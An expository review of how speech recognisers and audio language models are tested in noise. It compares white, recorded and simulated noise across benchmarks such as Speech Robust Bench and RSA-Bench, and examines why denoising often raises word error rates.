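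To score a recogniser, Shah and colleagues subtract its word error rate (WER) on clean speech from its WER on damaged speech. They then divide this increase by an estimate of how difficult the recording is, so that mistakes on lightly damaged audio count for more. The estimate comes from DNSMOS and PESQ, two programs that predict how people would rate sound quality.

This adjustment makes sense for averaging over very different kinds of damage, but it makes white noise and recorded noise harder to compare. At 30 dB, white noise has a difficulty score of 52.4 and ESC-50 noise has a score of 26.1, so the same increase in WER counts about twice as much with ESC-50 noise. At 0 dB, the scores still differ, at 100.9 and 72.8. Because the difficulty score reflects how bad a noise sounds rather than how many words a recogniser loses to it, the adjusted scores cannot show which noise causes more errors.

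Rankings are safer, because at each level the adjustment divides every system's score by the same number. Shah and colleagues don't report how well the rankings agree, but their scores for nine of the more accurate English recognisers are enough to calculate it. The ranking on the distant microphones at the dinner parties and meetings has a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking in recorded noise, 0.71 with the ranking in white noise, and 0.42 with the ranking by WER on clean speech. Even white noise is therefore a considerably better guide to the ranking on those microphones than clean speech is.

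The figure of 0.71 flatters white noise, however. It comes from separating five strong recognisers from four weak ones, which almost any noise test would do. The adjusted increases in WER for the five strong ones are:

| Recogniser | White noise | Recorded noise | Distant microphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6 | 4.2 | 48.3 |
| Canary 1B | 2.7 | 4.4 | 45.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 40.9 |
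| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 3.2 | 4.2 | 44.6 |
| Whisper medium | 3.3 | 2.8 | 41.8 |

Among these five systems, the ranking in white noise correlates negatively (−0.7) with the ranking on distant microphones. Parakeet RNN-T came first in white noise and last of the five on the distant microphones. With recorded noise, the two Whisper models led, as they did in the real rooms. The differences in white noise are small and five systems are very few, but a buyer choosing between good products also has to compare a few systems with small differences.

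The recorded-noise test may have produced the right order for real rooms partly because the recognisers that cope with recorded noise happen to be those that cope with echo. Distant microphones pick up a lot of echo, and Whisper handles it much better than Parakeet and Canary. Shah and colleagues also tested the recognisers on speech with simulated echo and no added noise, and this ranking agrees with the distant-microphone ranking just as well, at 0.95. The resemblance between recorded noise and real rooms may therefore not fully explain the result.

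The advantage of recorded noise also shrinks in a wider comparison of 22 recognisers, including many older and smaller ones. Their results on audiobooks with added noise predicted their ranking on CHiME-6's distant-microphone recordings with a correlation of 0.78 for white noise and 0.85 for recorded noise.

Model rankings also differ between sets of real recordings. With microphones worn by the speakers, Parakeet CTC 1.1B did better than Whisper large-v2 on the AMI meetings but worse on the CHiME-6 dinner parties. Canary came first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking that uses several collections of real speech, but fifth in *Speech Robust Bench*. Whisper large-v2 was tenth on the leaderboard and first in the benchmark. Shah and colleagues attribute Canary's lower place largely to its trouble with echo and special effects. Hammond demands that researchers name the conditions they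 want to generalise to, and this applies to natural recordings as well as artificial ones.

Developers could learn very little from added noise about the size of the errors on distant microphones. Whisper large-v2's adjusted increase was 2.9 in white noise, 3.1 in recorded noise and 40.9 on distant-microphone recordings of dinner parties. Two of the four noise levels were so mild that they would hardly affect a good recogniser. The dinner parties also contain interruptions, unfinished sentences and people talking over each other, none of which is reproduced by adding noise to an audiobook, so the difference between 3 and 41 does not measure the effect of realistic noise alone.

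Later work applied the benchmark to audio language models, which take sound as input and answer questions about it. In *AHELM* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest WER, at 3.9%, and a preview version of GPT-4o Audio from October 2024 had the highest, at 82.2%. Three of the top five systems were pipelines in which a dedicated recogniser transcribes the speech before a language model reads it. This fits *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, where a Whisper pipeline lost between 0.5% and 4.2% of its accuracy in babble at 0 dB and models that take in the sound directly lost between 3.9% and 12.7% on two of the tasks. But *AHELM* reports a single WER for each model, which doesn't show whether the errors came from hiss or from recorded sounds.

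### What white noise can show by itself

Many tests of audio language models use only white noise. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-Audio to compare two spoken replies and decide which was better or whether they tied. The replies were synthesised from written chatbot conversations. The researchers added increasing amounts of white Gaussian noise and measured how often the model kept its original verdict. At an SNR of 1 dB, it kept 85%, 93% and 73% of its verdicts in the categories they call chosen, not chosen and tie. They expected 33% if the noise had completely destroyed the speech, and concluded that the model is highly robust to acoustic noise.

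The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that hiss at this level rarely changes which reply GPT-4o-Audio judges to be better. It provides little evidence about judgments in a café or a classroom, partly because white noise contains no other voices. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, one background talker reduced the models' accuracy more than white noise did at 5 dB and below. The synthesised speech also lacked echo and the raised voices of people trying to be heard over noise.

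A judge can also tolerate some misheard words, because it can often choose between two replies from their general sense, whereas a voice assistant that mishears "nine" as "five" opens the wrong page. The judge may not even need the general sense. When people had rated two replies as equally good, GPT-4o-Audio tended to prefer the longer one, and hiss does not hide a reply's length. The model also tended to prefer whichever reply came first. A judge that heard nothing and always chose the first reply would keep every verdict that had favoured the first reply, so the share of unchanged verdicts could stay well above 33% even if the judge understood no speech.

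A verdict that stays the same under noise may also be wrong. Even without noise, Manakul and colleagues found that about 10% of GPT-4o-Audio's judgements were unstable when they swapped the order of the replies. By comparison, a 7% change in one category is modest and a 27% change among ties is substantial. To learn how the model judges in real environments, researchers would have to repeat the test with recorded noise at the same SNR and compare its verdicts with those of human judges.

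The noise level at which performance collapses depends on the task and the model as well as the noise, so a claim that a model "holds up until 0 dB" may not apply to other tests. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), Audio Flamingo 3 and a Qwen2.5 model were asked questions such as which animal was making a sound or what emotion a speaker was expressing. They kept their accuracy in white noise down to 0 dB and then got much worse. The voice models that answered spoken general-knowledge questions had already lost 16 percentage points on average at 0 dB in the same kind of noise.

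One advantage of white noise is that it makes a model's invented sounds easier to identify. A street recording contains real background sounds that the model could be describing. At −20 dB, white noise has a hundred times the power of the original audio, so a model that still describes what it hears in detail is probably making it up. Audio Flamingo 3 did this on one set of questions. Its written reasoning scored 3.57 for consistency at −20 dB, close to the 3.65 it scored when the researchers masked the audio completely, and not far below the 4.44 it scored at 20 dB.

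Changing the colour of generated noise does not necessarily make it a better substitute for the noise of a real place. In *The Talking Robot*, Whisper got 9.2% of characters wrong in pink noise at 5 dB and 8.6% in brown noise, both only slightly worse than in white noise. The robots' own system had the lowest error rate in all three. The experiment included no recordings of machinery or ventilation, so it cannot show whether pink and brown noise resemble them closely enough to predict errors.

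### Noise for training and noise for testing

*NOPE-HYPE* provides the clearest evidence against Gaussian noise, in an experiment that fine-tuned Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T to turn English speech into Hindi text. Each model had the same 50-hour training budget under every noise condition, followed by a five-hour test. WER here compares the output with a reference translation, so a good translation in different words still counts as partly wrong, and the rates are high even without noise.

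| Noise in the training speech | SeamlessM4T WER | Whisper WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 57.2% |
| Gaussian | 44.7% | 62.7% |
| Pink, at 10 dB | 43.1% | 57.0% |
| Recordings of 12 environments | 42.9% | 55.6% |
| Simulator | 42.2% | 55.5% |

Gaussian noise was worse than no noise, by 5.5 points for Whisper. Pink noise barely changed WER. Real recordings helped a little, and the simulator did about as well. In another part of the study, repeated runs of SeamlessM4T with the same settings had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 2.6 points on noisy speech, so most of the differences in the table are too small to rely on. The exception is the harm that Gaussian noise did to Whisper, but the researchers report the level of the pink noise and not of the Gaussian noise, and a harsher level could account for part of the damage. They also don't specify whether the table shows results on clean or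 noisy speech.

The simulator first measures, in recordings of real places, the average spectrum, how the loudness drifts, and how often sudden sounds occur. It then shapes random noise to the same spectrum, varies its loudness over time, and adds short bursts. Finally, it mixes in snippets of recorded speech as background chatter. Because the simulator relies on recordings, its success is not evidence for noise generated from a simple formula.

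The researchers also switched off parts of the simulator to see which mattered. SeamlessM4T's WER on noisy speech was 46.5% after training with noise that matched only the spectrum, and 44.6% with the full simulator. Adding chatter lowered WER from 46.4% to 45.0%, but it hardly mattered whether the chatter was continuous or came in bursts. Simulated echo raised WER from 45.9% to 48.0%, perhaps because it didn't match the echo in the test, as Attia and colleagues suspected in their classroom experiment.

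None of this proves that Gaussian noise is a bad test. Training noise is good if it produces a better recogniser, while test noise is good if the scores predict performance elsewhere, and noise can meet one criterion without meeting the other. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper for Javanese and Sundanese with either added noise or SpecAugment, which blanks out random blocks of time and frequency in the training audio. Both made the models considerably more robust. For the medium-sized Whisper model at low SNRs, this kind of training lowered the WER on Javanese from 225% to 112%. Real rooms don't delete such blocks from sound, so a training method can work well without resembling the conditions it prepares a model for.

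The reverse problem arises when a model has been trained on the noise used in the test. The robots' system in *The Talking Robot* had this advantage, and using realistic recordings does not prevent it. *Speech Robust Bench* includes noise from MUSAN, so the score of a recogniser trained on MUSAN clips would overstate how well it handles unfamiliar sounds. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping some kinds of noise out of the training data.

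*NOPE-HYPE* includes a small experiment that trained SeamlessM4T with nine different simulator settings and tested the resulting models in both real and simulated noise. Average WERs ranged from 43.7% to 45.6% in real noise and from 43.3% to 45.6% in simulated noise, so simulated noise closely predicted the size of the errors in real noise. The models' rankings in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.83. But clean speech predicts the ranking in real noise almost as well, at 0.78, and only about 2 percentage points separate the best model from the worst. All nine were also versions of one model trained on the simulator's output. A stronger check would use recognisers of different designs that had not been trained on that output.

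## RSA-Bench: speech mixed with up to four environmental recordings

Most tests of recorded noise add one background at a time, but a farmyard or a playground has several sounds at once. RSA-Bench overlays up to four environmental recordings on clean speech and tests eleven audio language models on the result. Zhang and colleagues released the benchmark in January 2026 and published it in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July. They argue that existing tests rely mainly on Gaussian noise or a single interfering sound, and so miss the layered backgrounds of real places. Some of the failures are severe, but several features of the mixtures make it hard to tell what caused them.

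### How the mixtures are made

The interfering sounds come from ESC-50. Piczak, in *ESC-50*, sorted 2,000 five-second clips into 50 classes such as dogs, rain and door knocks, with 40 clips in each. Piczak cut the clips by hand from field recordings on Freesound, a website where people share sounds. Zhang and colleagues built four scenarios with four kinds of sound in each:

| Scenario | Sounds |
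|---|---|
| Pasture | Cows, dogs, hens, sheep |
| Extreme Weather | Rain, wind, thunder, wind chimes |
| Classroom | Ticking clock, coughing, typing, drinking |
| Outdoors | Children playing, birdsong, a stream, footsteps on grass |

For each speech clip, a program picks *K* noise clips at random from one scenario, with *K* ranging from 1 to 4. It trims noise clips that are longer than the speech and repeats shorter ones. A five-second noise clip therefore plays three times during a 15-second sentence, and a single cough in that clip repeats every five seconds.

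The program then sets the level of each noise and adds everything together:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{R_s}{R_{w_k}}, \qquad x[n] = \text{clip}\left(s[n] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, w_k[n],\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

Here *s* is the speech, *w*ₖ is the *k*th noise, and *R* is the root-mean-square amplitude of each. The scaling factor λ gives every noise the same power as the speech. The last step, clipping, cuts off any part of the wave beyond ±1, the range that the audio file allows. This flattens the loudest peaks and adds distortion. The paper doesn't report how often clipping happens.

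Zhang and colleagues define λ as this ratio but then write that they fix it at 1 in their experiments, which is inconsistent unless every noise already had the same amplitude as the speech. Perhaps they matched the levels first and then applied λ as an additional gain, where a value of 1 changes nothing. In that case, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 0 dB with one sound and about −6 dB with four. Or perhaps they used 1 in place of the ratio and added each clip at its file's original level. Typing may then be much quieter than rain, and the scenarios may differ simply in loudness. The paper doesn't specify which they did, so anyone comparing the scenarios should first measure the SNRs of the released mixtures.

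On either reading, each extra sound adds noise power as well as variety, so a rise in errors with *K* can't show that variety is harmful. *Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?* introduces SSEU-Bench, a benchmark that accounts for energy differences between speech and other sounds. RSA-Bench could separate the two effects by also testing every *K* at the same total noise level.

### Tasks, models and scoring

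Zhang and colleagues divide their six tasks into two groups. The perception tasks are transcribing audiobook sentences, recognising a speaker's gender and recognising a speaker's emotion. The reasoning tasks are spoken arithmetic, answering questions about a spoken passage and following spoken instructions. Transcription and emotion recognition have about 2,600 clips each, gender recognition has 1,000, question answering has 400, and arithmetic and instruction following have 100 each. Every clip appears in one clean condition and 16 noisy ones (four scenarios with four values of *K*), for a total of more than 100,000 noisy clips.

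The eleven models include several from Alibaba's Qwen family, Step-Audio 2 mini, MERaLiON, SALMONN, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal and a small audio version of GPT-4o. They date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current systems.

RSA-Bench scores transcripts by word error rate (WER) and arithmetic answers by whether the number is exactly right. For the other four tasks, GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with a reference and gives it 0 to 5 points, which the paper converts to a percentage. GPT-4o-mini is instructed to give 0 to any refusal or non-committal answer, so a low score can mean that a model misheard the audio or declined to answer. Phi-4-multimodal scored only 38.7% on gender with clean speech, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between male and female. Refusals or vague answers are a more likely explanation than mishearing, since the model had the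 lowest WER on clean speech.

### Results outdoors

The Outdoors scenario caused the most damage. These are the scores of Qwen3-Omni, one of the best models on clean speech:

| Sounds added | Transcription (WER) | Arithmetic | Gender | Emotion | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 91% | 95.9% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 63% | 92.5% | 34.1% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
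| 2 | 48.4% | 40% | 91.3% | 33.6% | 81.0% | 58.4% |
| 3 | 259.6% | 18% | 88.4% | 33.4% | 75.7% | 41.4% |
| 4 | 557.2% | 5% | 88.9% | 34.1% | 73.5% | 17.8% |

The other models also lost nearly all their accuracy on arithmetic questions. With four outdoor sounds, none of the eleven models got more than 6 of the 100 questions right, although in quiet six of them had got at least 75 right and three more had got over 60. A fall this large could not be chance, though a difference of a few questions between two models easily could be.

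### Why a transcript can be 557% wrong

Extra words count as errors, and audio language models can produce many of them. One sentence in the benchmark is "Why fades the lotus of the water". A model recognized most of the sentence but, instead of transcribing it, answered that the lotus of the water fades because it is a metaphor for the fleeting beauty of life. The scoring program counted 2 missing words and 14 extra ones, and 16 errors in a seven-word sentence give a WER of 229%.

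Another model correctly transcribed the first six words of a 14-word sentence ("The modern organization of industry works") and then repeated "works" until it stopped. This produced 24 errors, for a WER of 171%. More repetitions would have raised the WER further, even though the model would have recognized just as much of the speech.

A few such loops can dominate an average. If a model responds to a 20-word sentence by repeating one word 500 times, its WER for that clip is about 2,500%. If it does this on one clip in five and transcribes the rest perfectly, its average WER is about 500%. Qwen3-Omni's 557% could therefore come from a minority of clips, and the figure depends on the maximum answer length the researchers allowed. Zhang and colleagues show examples of both kinds of failure but don't report how common they are.

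Runaway answers also distort the ranking of models. With three added sounds, Qwen3-Omni had the lowest WER of the eleven models in the Classroom scenario and the second highest in Outdoors. But it led in arithmetic in all four scenarios, including Outdoors, so it was probably still recognizing more of the speech than most of the other models. The rank correlation between the published Classroom and Outdoors WERs is 0.49, and it rises to 0.89 without Qwen3-Omni. Most of the change in WER ranking between the two scenarios therefore comes from this one model's runaway answers.

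Some of the WERs on clean speech have a similar problem. The GPT-4o model had a WER of 50% on clearly read audiobooks, and Qwen2.5-Omni had 23%. Both did well on arithmetic and questions without background noise, so they can't have misrecognized that many words. They more likely added comments or ignored the instruction to transcribe. For audio language models, the WER in this benchmark therefore reflects both speech recognition and instruction following. Reporting the share of clips with answers much longer than the speech, alongside a WER capped at 100% per clip, would separate the two.

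### Is reasoning more fragile than perception?

Zhang and colleagues draw three main conclusions. One is a "perception-cognition gap", in which models keep much of their ability to recognise simple features of speech but lose their ability to reason about it. The median scores of all the models Outdoors give a less tidy picture:

| Task | Group | No added sound | Four outdoor sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
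| Gender (ten models) | Perception | 89% | 79% |
| Emotion | Perception | 52% | 29% |
| Transcription (WER) | Perception | 4% | 96% |
| Questions about a passage | Reasoning | 81% | 67% |
| Instructions | Reasoning | 71% | 12% |
| Arithmetic | Reasoning | 75% | 3% |

The results fit the theory only in part. As it predicts, gender recognition holds up, while arithmetic and instruction following collapse. But emotion recognition loses nearly half its score and transcription fails almost completely, though both are perception tasks. The median score for answering questions about a passage, a reasoning task, falls by only about a sixth.

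The amount of speech a model must recognize for each task explains these results better. A few clear vowels are enough to suggest whether a speaker is male or female, and a random guess is right half the time. In contrast, one of the arithmetic questions is 660 minus 458, which takes eight words to say, and mishearing any of them usually makes the answer wrong. If a model recognizes each word correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all eight right 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. A model with a WER of 10% could therefore lose more than half its arithmetic score even if the noise doesn't affect its reasoning.

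The results roughly fit this calculation. With three Classroom sounds, Qwen2-Audio had a WER of 10.0% and kept half its clean arithmetic score (33% against 66%). With three Pasture sounds, Qwen3-Omni had a WER of 10.6% and kept slightly less than half (44% against 91%). MERaLiON kept 70% of its clean score at a similar WER. The transcription and arithmetic clips contain different speech, so the comparison is only approximate. A direct test would have each model transcribe the arithmetic question before answering it, then check how often it failed on questions it had transcribed correctly.

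Scores on questions about a passage may also be high because models can answer some of the questions without listening. One example asks how long Martin Luther's theses took to spread through Germany once printed, and another asks whose English Bible the Luther Bible influenced. In reply to the first, a model gave a general history of the Reformation. With four animal sounds mixed in, the GPT-4o model's score on such questions barely changed (86.6% in quiet, 86.0% with the sounds), while its arithmetic score fell from 93% to 15%. Testing the models without audio would show how much of the score comes from memory.

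Masking doesn't easily explain the drop in emotion scores, because most of it comes with the first added sound, however mild. One Classroom sound raised Qwen3-Omni's WER by less than half a percentage point, to 2.2%, but lowered its emotion score by 14 points. Three more Classroom sounds then made almost no difference. The models may be treating any background sound as a clue to the speaker's mood. In one published example, a model called a speaker "playful and affectionate" partly because of birdsong that Zhang and colleagues had added. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer full marks because the right answer was "positive". Recorded sounds are useful here because generated hiss would not have revealed this type of failure.

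The emotion scores are also unstable. MERaLiON scores 55.1% with four outdoor sounds in one of the paper's tables and 45.4% in another. Differences of a few points on this task are therefore weak evidence, although the overall drop is much larger for most models.

### Are voice-like sounds the most harmful?

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that sounds resembling the human voice do far more harm than mechanical noise. The evidence is the comparison of scenarios with three added sounds:

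| Scenario | Median WER | Median arithmetic score | Qwen3-Omni's WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | 18% | 47% | 4.8% |
| Pasture | 37% | 22% | 10.6% |
| Extreme Weather | 47% | 13% | 43.2% |
| Outdoors | 62% | 6% | 259.6% |

Outdoors is the only scenario with children, but it also has birds, footsteps and a stream, which makes a continuous noise much like the rain in Extreme Weather. The Classroom has coughing, a human vocal sound, yet it is the easiest scenario. Pasture is easier than Extreme Weather, although the calls of cows and sheep resemble voices more than wind and rain do. No scenario consists of machinery, so the benchmark has no proper example of the mechanical noise in the comparison.

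The recordings labelled as children playing may be of laughter. Piczak's classes include laughing, crying babies and footsteps, but not children playing. The January abstract gave background laughter as its example of a voice-like sound, and Zhang and colleagues changed the example to children playing in the published abstract.

Loudness alone might explain the difference between scenarios. Four Classroom sounds gave Qwen2-Audio a WER of 14.6%. One outdoor sound gave it 8.5%, and two gave it 19.7%, so about 1.5 outdoor sounds raise WER as much as four Classroom sounds. Cutting the number of equally loud sounds from 4 to 1.5 reduces their total power by 10 log₁₀(4 ÷ 1.5), or about 4 dB. The same calculation gives about 5 dB for MERaLiON and Step-Audio 2. If the outdoor clips were 4 or 5 dB louder than the Classroom clips, that could explain the whole gap in these models' WERs, even if voices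 had no special effect. Recordings that different people made with different equipment can easily vary by that much, unless the program matched their levels.

Even at matched levels, the sounds would differ in timing. A half-second cough in an otherwise silent five-second clip leaves 90% of the speech clean, however loud the cough is, whereas a stream with the same average power runs through all of it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mild results in the Classroom to the silences between sounds rather than to how much the sounds resemble the voice.

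With a single sound, Qwen3-Omni did about equally well Outdoors (5.7% WER) and in Extreme Weather (5.3%), but with four sounds its WER rose to 557% and 95% respectively. If a voice-like sound such as the children explains the Outdoors results, it should also do noticeable harm by itself. But the program picks sounds at random, so presumably only about a quarter of the single-sound clips contain the children, and an average over all four kinds of sound could hide their effect. Zhang and colleagues could check this without new recordings by reporting the single-sound results for each kind of sound at a measured SNR.

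The claim is plausible, since a single competing talker harmed Whisper more than cafeteria noise did and, at low SNRs, harmed the models in *TELEVAL* more than white noise did. But those experiments used real speech, which a model can mistake for the user's words. Laughter and shouting contain few words, so the results may not apply to them.

### The missing comparison with Gaussian noise

RSA-Bench is meant to improve on Gaussian noise, but none of its 17 conditions uses it. The benchmark therefore can't show that its soundscapes lead to different conclusions than Gaussian noise would. Gaussian noise at the same levels might also have severely impaired arithmetic, done little harm to gender recognition and caused loops in Qwen3-Omni. In *TELEVAL*, voice models ranked in nearly the same order under white noise as under babble, and white noise caused more errors than babble at 0 dB.

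The comparison would be easy to add, because the same program could mix white noise into the same speech at the measured SNR of each existing mixture. If the models ranked in the same order, the recorded sounds would add little for a buyer. If white noise caused a similar number of errors but fewer loops or irrelevant comments, the recorded sounds would be useful mainly for finding types of failure. Testing a third kind of noise, with the average spectrum of each scenario but no distinct events, would show whether the content of the sounds matters or only the frequencies they cover.

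### What the mixtures leave out

Zhang and colleagues describe their scenes as high-fidelity simulations and say they put ecological validity ahead of artificial difficulty. But the speech in the transcription task comes from people reading audiobooks into a nearby microphone, and the benchmark adds no simulated echo or microphone distance to place them in a field or a classroom. Distant microphones were by far the hardest condition in *Speech Robust Bench*. Each noise clip also keeps whatever echo its original location had, so one mixture can combine the acoustics of five places.

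The readers also heard none of the noise, so their speech lacks the Lombard effect. Someone talking through a thunderstorm would raise their voice, wait for the thunder to pass, or repeat a word that it had covered. The lack of a Lombard effect can make the test too hard, because a raised voice is easier to recognise in noise. The lack of echo makes the test too easy, so there is no simple correction for the two errors together.

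The sounds in a scene don't affect each other either, because the program picks the clips independently and starts them all at the beginning of the sentence. In a real storm, the wind that roars in the microphone also rings the chimes, and in a real farmyard one barking dog may set off another.

The scenario names could therefore mislead developers. Qwen3-Omni's 4.8% WER in the Classroom scenario measures how well it transcribes an audiobook while someone types, coughs or drinks nearby. The test doesn't cover children's speech, chatter or a teacher at the far end of the room, so the result doesn't show that the model is nearly ready for schools. *SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) uses a different design, testing whether models understand background sounds as well as speech.

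### Removing the noise made transcription worse

The third conclusion is a "denoising paradox": speech enhancement often makes the models' results worse. Zhang and colleagues ran the Pasture and Classroom mixtures through four enhancement programs before giving them to Qwen2-Audio, MERaLiON and Step-Audio 2. These are Qwen2-Audio's WERs in the Classroom scenario:

| Processing | 1 sound | 2 sounds | 3 sounds | 4 sounds |
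|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| Audio-Denoising | 5.6% | 10.9% | 18.7% | 30.6% |
| DeepFilterNet | 7.7% | 14.0% | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| RNNoise | 7.7% | 15.1% | 24.6% | 36.5% |
| noisereduce | 12.9% | 24.2% | 38.6% | 55.7% |

Every program raised the WER at every noise level. The same was true in Pasture and for MERaLiON, so WER rose in all 64 comparisons. Arithmetic also got worse in all 64. Qwen2-Audio even made fewer errors with four untreated Classroom sounds than with the much quieter mixture of three sounds after any of the programs had processed it.

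On the other tasks, enhancement sometimes helped a little. DeepFilterNet raised Qwen2-Audio's score on questions about a passage from 78.7% to 81.3% with one Classroom sound, and Audio-Denoising raised the model's score on instructions from 45.6% to 47.4% with two. MERaLiON gained 4 points on questions with three Pasture sounds, but its score without enhancement (73.7%) is oddly lower than its score with four sounds (78.9%), so the gain may reflect an error in the baseline. None of these gains is large compared with the disagreements between the paper's tables.

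The test scenarios put at least one enhancement program, noisereduce, at a disadvantage. The version tested is designed for steady noise, such as a fan, and the recordings included barking dogs and coughs. Continuous rain would have suited it better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test enhancement on the Extreme Weather scenario. The poor result is good evidence against using noisereduce on irregular sounds, but weaker evidence against enhancement in general.

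### Where processing artefacts come from

Processing artefacts are changes that an enhancement program makes to the sound by mistake. Most programs of this kind divide the sound into time-frequency tiles, estimate how much of each tile is noise, and turn the noisy tiles down. In noisereduce, the decision is all or nothing. The program measures the average level μ of the noise in each frequency band and its standard deviation σ, and it keeps a tile only if the level *Y* exceeds a threshold:

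$$|Y| > \mu + c\,\sigma$$

The constant *c* sets how strict the program is. Suppose the noise in one band has an average level of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and *c* is 1.5. The threshold is then 1.45. A tile containing a faint "f" and some noise might have a level of 1.3, so the program deletes it, and "feet" starts to sound like "eat". Elsewhere, a random peak in the noise might reach 1.6, so the program keeps it. The peak becomes a short isolated chirp because the program has silenced the tiles around it, and audio engineers call such chirps musical noise.

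Raising *c* removes more chirps but also more consonants. The program also needs an estimate of the noise. If it measures the noise during a quiet moment and a dog then barks, the bark is far above the threshold and passes through.

Other programs use a neural network to choose how far to turn down each tile or band, which avoids some of the abrupt edges. But a program that only turns tiles up or down changes the speech and noise in a tile by the same amount, so the SNR within the tile stays the same. It lowers the total noise by turning down the tiles where noise dominates, along with any speech in them. A recogniser that has already learned to ignore such tiles gains little from this. Beamforming uses several microphones to get information about the direction of each sound, which none of these programs has.

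A program can also work as designed without helping a recogniser. RNNoise was designed to make calls easier for people to listen to. MetricGAN+ is trained to raise automatic scores for sound quality and intelligibility, and its training does not penalise losing details that only a recogniser uses. De Oliveira and colleagues found that such scores can be a poor guide even to how people judge the sound.

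### Generated noise exaggerates the harm from denoising

*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical speech, shows that the harm also depends on the kind of noise. The researchers used 500 mock consultations recorded by employees of EkaCare, an Indian health technology company. They added hospital background noise, short sounds such as beeps and slamming doors, or Gaussian noise, each at three levels. Four recognisers then transcribed the recordings with and without MetricGAN+. The researchers used a version of WER that treats, for example, "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same.

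With the original recordings included, there were 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, and MetricGAN+ raised the error rate in all of them. The average increase was 4.3 percentage points with hospital noise, 3.1 with short sounds and 16.2 with Gaussian noise. The table gives the error rates before and after processing, at the strongest level of each noise:

| Recogniser | Hospital noise at 10 dB | Gaussian noise |
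|---|---|---|
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% → 9.2% | 7.7% → 22.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% → 12.3% | 11.2% → 57.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8% → 25.8% | 16.2% → 51.1% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% → 16.8% | 15.6% → 27.5% |

A test with Gaussian noise would correctly show that this denoiser does harm, but it would greatly overestimate the harm in hospital noise, by a factor of nine for Gemini. It would also give the wrong ranking, because after denoising, Gemini came second of the four recognisers in hospital noise but last in Gaussian noise. Without denoising, the same two recognisers came first and second in both noises, so the choice of noise mattered more with the denoiser than without it.

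The levels of the two noises may not match. Chondhekar and colleagues set the Gaussian noise by amplitude, up to 0.017, instead of by SNR. If the speech had a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, the SNR at the strongest setting would be 9.4 dB, close to the 10 dB of the hospital noise, but it would differ for louder or quieter speech. Error rates without denoising were also higher in Gaussian noise, so some of the extra harm may have occurred because that speech was already harder to recognize. They tested only one denoiser and no SNRs below 0 dB.

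They suggest two explanations for their results. Modern recognisers learn from large amounts of noisy audio, so they may already cope with noise and gain little from its removal. The denoiser may also introduce artefacts that are rare in natural speech. The recordings without added noise support the second explanation, because the error rate still rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points where the denoiser had little to remove.

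Enhancement does help some systems. According to Chondhekar and colleagues, older recognisers trained only on clean speech benefited substantially, while later studies found mixed results that depended on the recogniser and the noise. In an experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, for example, enhancement helped QuartzNet but not Parakeet. Separating a speaker's voice from a competing talker's can also help a strong recogniser, as VisualVoice did for Whisper. These results fit the idea that enhancement helps when the noise causes more recognition errors than the artefacts do. Enhancement might help more often if denoisers were trained to reduce a recogniser's errors instead of to please listeners.

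### Noise suppression inside devices

A developer who leaves denoising out of their software may still receive denoised audio. Chondhekar and colleagues began their study because EkaCare's own transcription product had this problem. Most of its users record with a single microphone on computers and other non-mobile devices, and the operating system often applies noise suppression or echo cancellation before the product receives the sound. The recogniser then has to transcribe audio that was processed for human listeners.

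RSA-Bench's main results come from mixtures without noise suppression, so they apply to a model that receives the microphone's raw signal. If a laptop's noise suppression behaved like DeepFilterNet, Qwen2-Audio's WER with four Classroom sounds would rise from 15% to about 33%. Actual laptops might do better or worse, since manufacturers use different programs and change them in updates.

A test of a voice product should therefore run its mixtures through the noise suppression that the product's users have. The suppression has to come after the mixing, as it does on a real device, because its artefacts depend on how the speech and noise overlap. The most direct method is to play the mixture to the device through a loudspeaker, although this adds the echo of the test room. Developers could also test with the suppression on and off to decide whether to ask the operating system for unprocessed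 sound, where it offers that choice.

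## The same sentences recorded in noise and simulated

*Speech Robust Bench* compares audiobooks with added noise to real dinner parties, so the words, talkers, rooms and noise all differ. Paired data remove most of these differences. Someone reads a sentence aloud in a noisy place. Researchers build an artificial copy by mixing a quiet recording of the same sentence with noise from the same place, at the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If a recogniser makes more errors on one version, either the simulation is inaccurate or the two readings happened to differ.

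The best-known paired test is CHiME-3, from 2015. Its recognisers are long out of date, so its error rates are only of historical interest. But the reasons its simulation succeeded or failed are still relevant, because echoes reach microphones in the same way as before and people still lower their voices on a bus.

### Doubts about the first two challenges

The first two CHiME challenges, held between 2011 and 2013, used only artificial mixtures. Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2017), in *The CHiME challenges*, describe how the organisers used a dummy head with a microphone in each ear to record more than 20 hours of noise in a family's living room, including a television, a games console and children playing. They measured room impulse responses from a spot two metres in front of the head, and used them to make studio recordings of six-word commands sound as if someone had spoken them there.

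CHiME-1 set the SNR of each command, between −6 and 9 dB, by placing the command at a moment when the household was loud or quiet enough, rather than by changing the volume of the noise. In CHiME-2, which added longer sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the living room seldom stayed loud enough for a whole sentence at the lowest SNRs, so the organisers had to rescale some of the signals.

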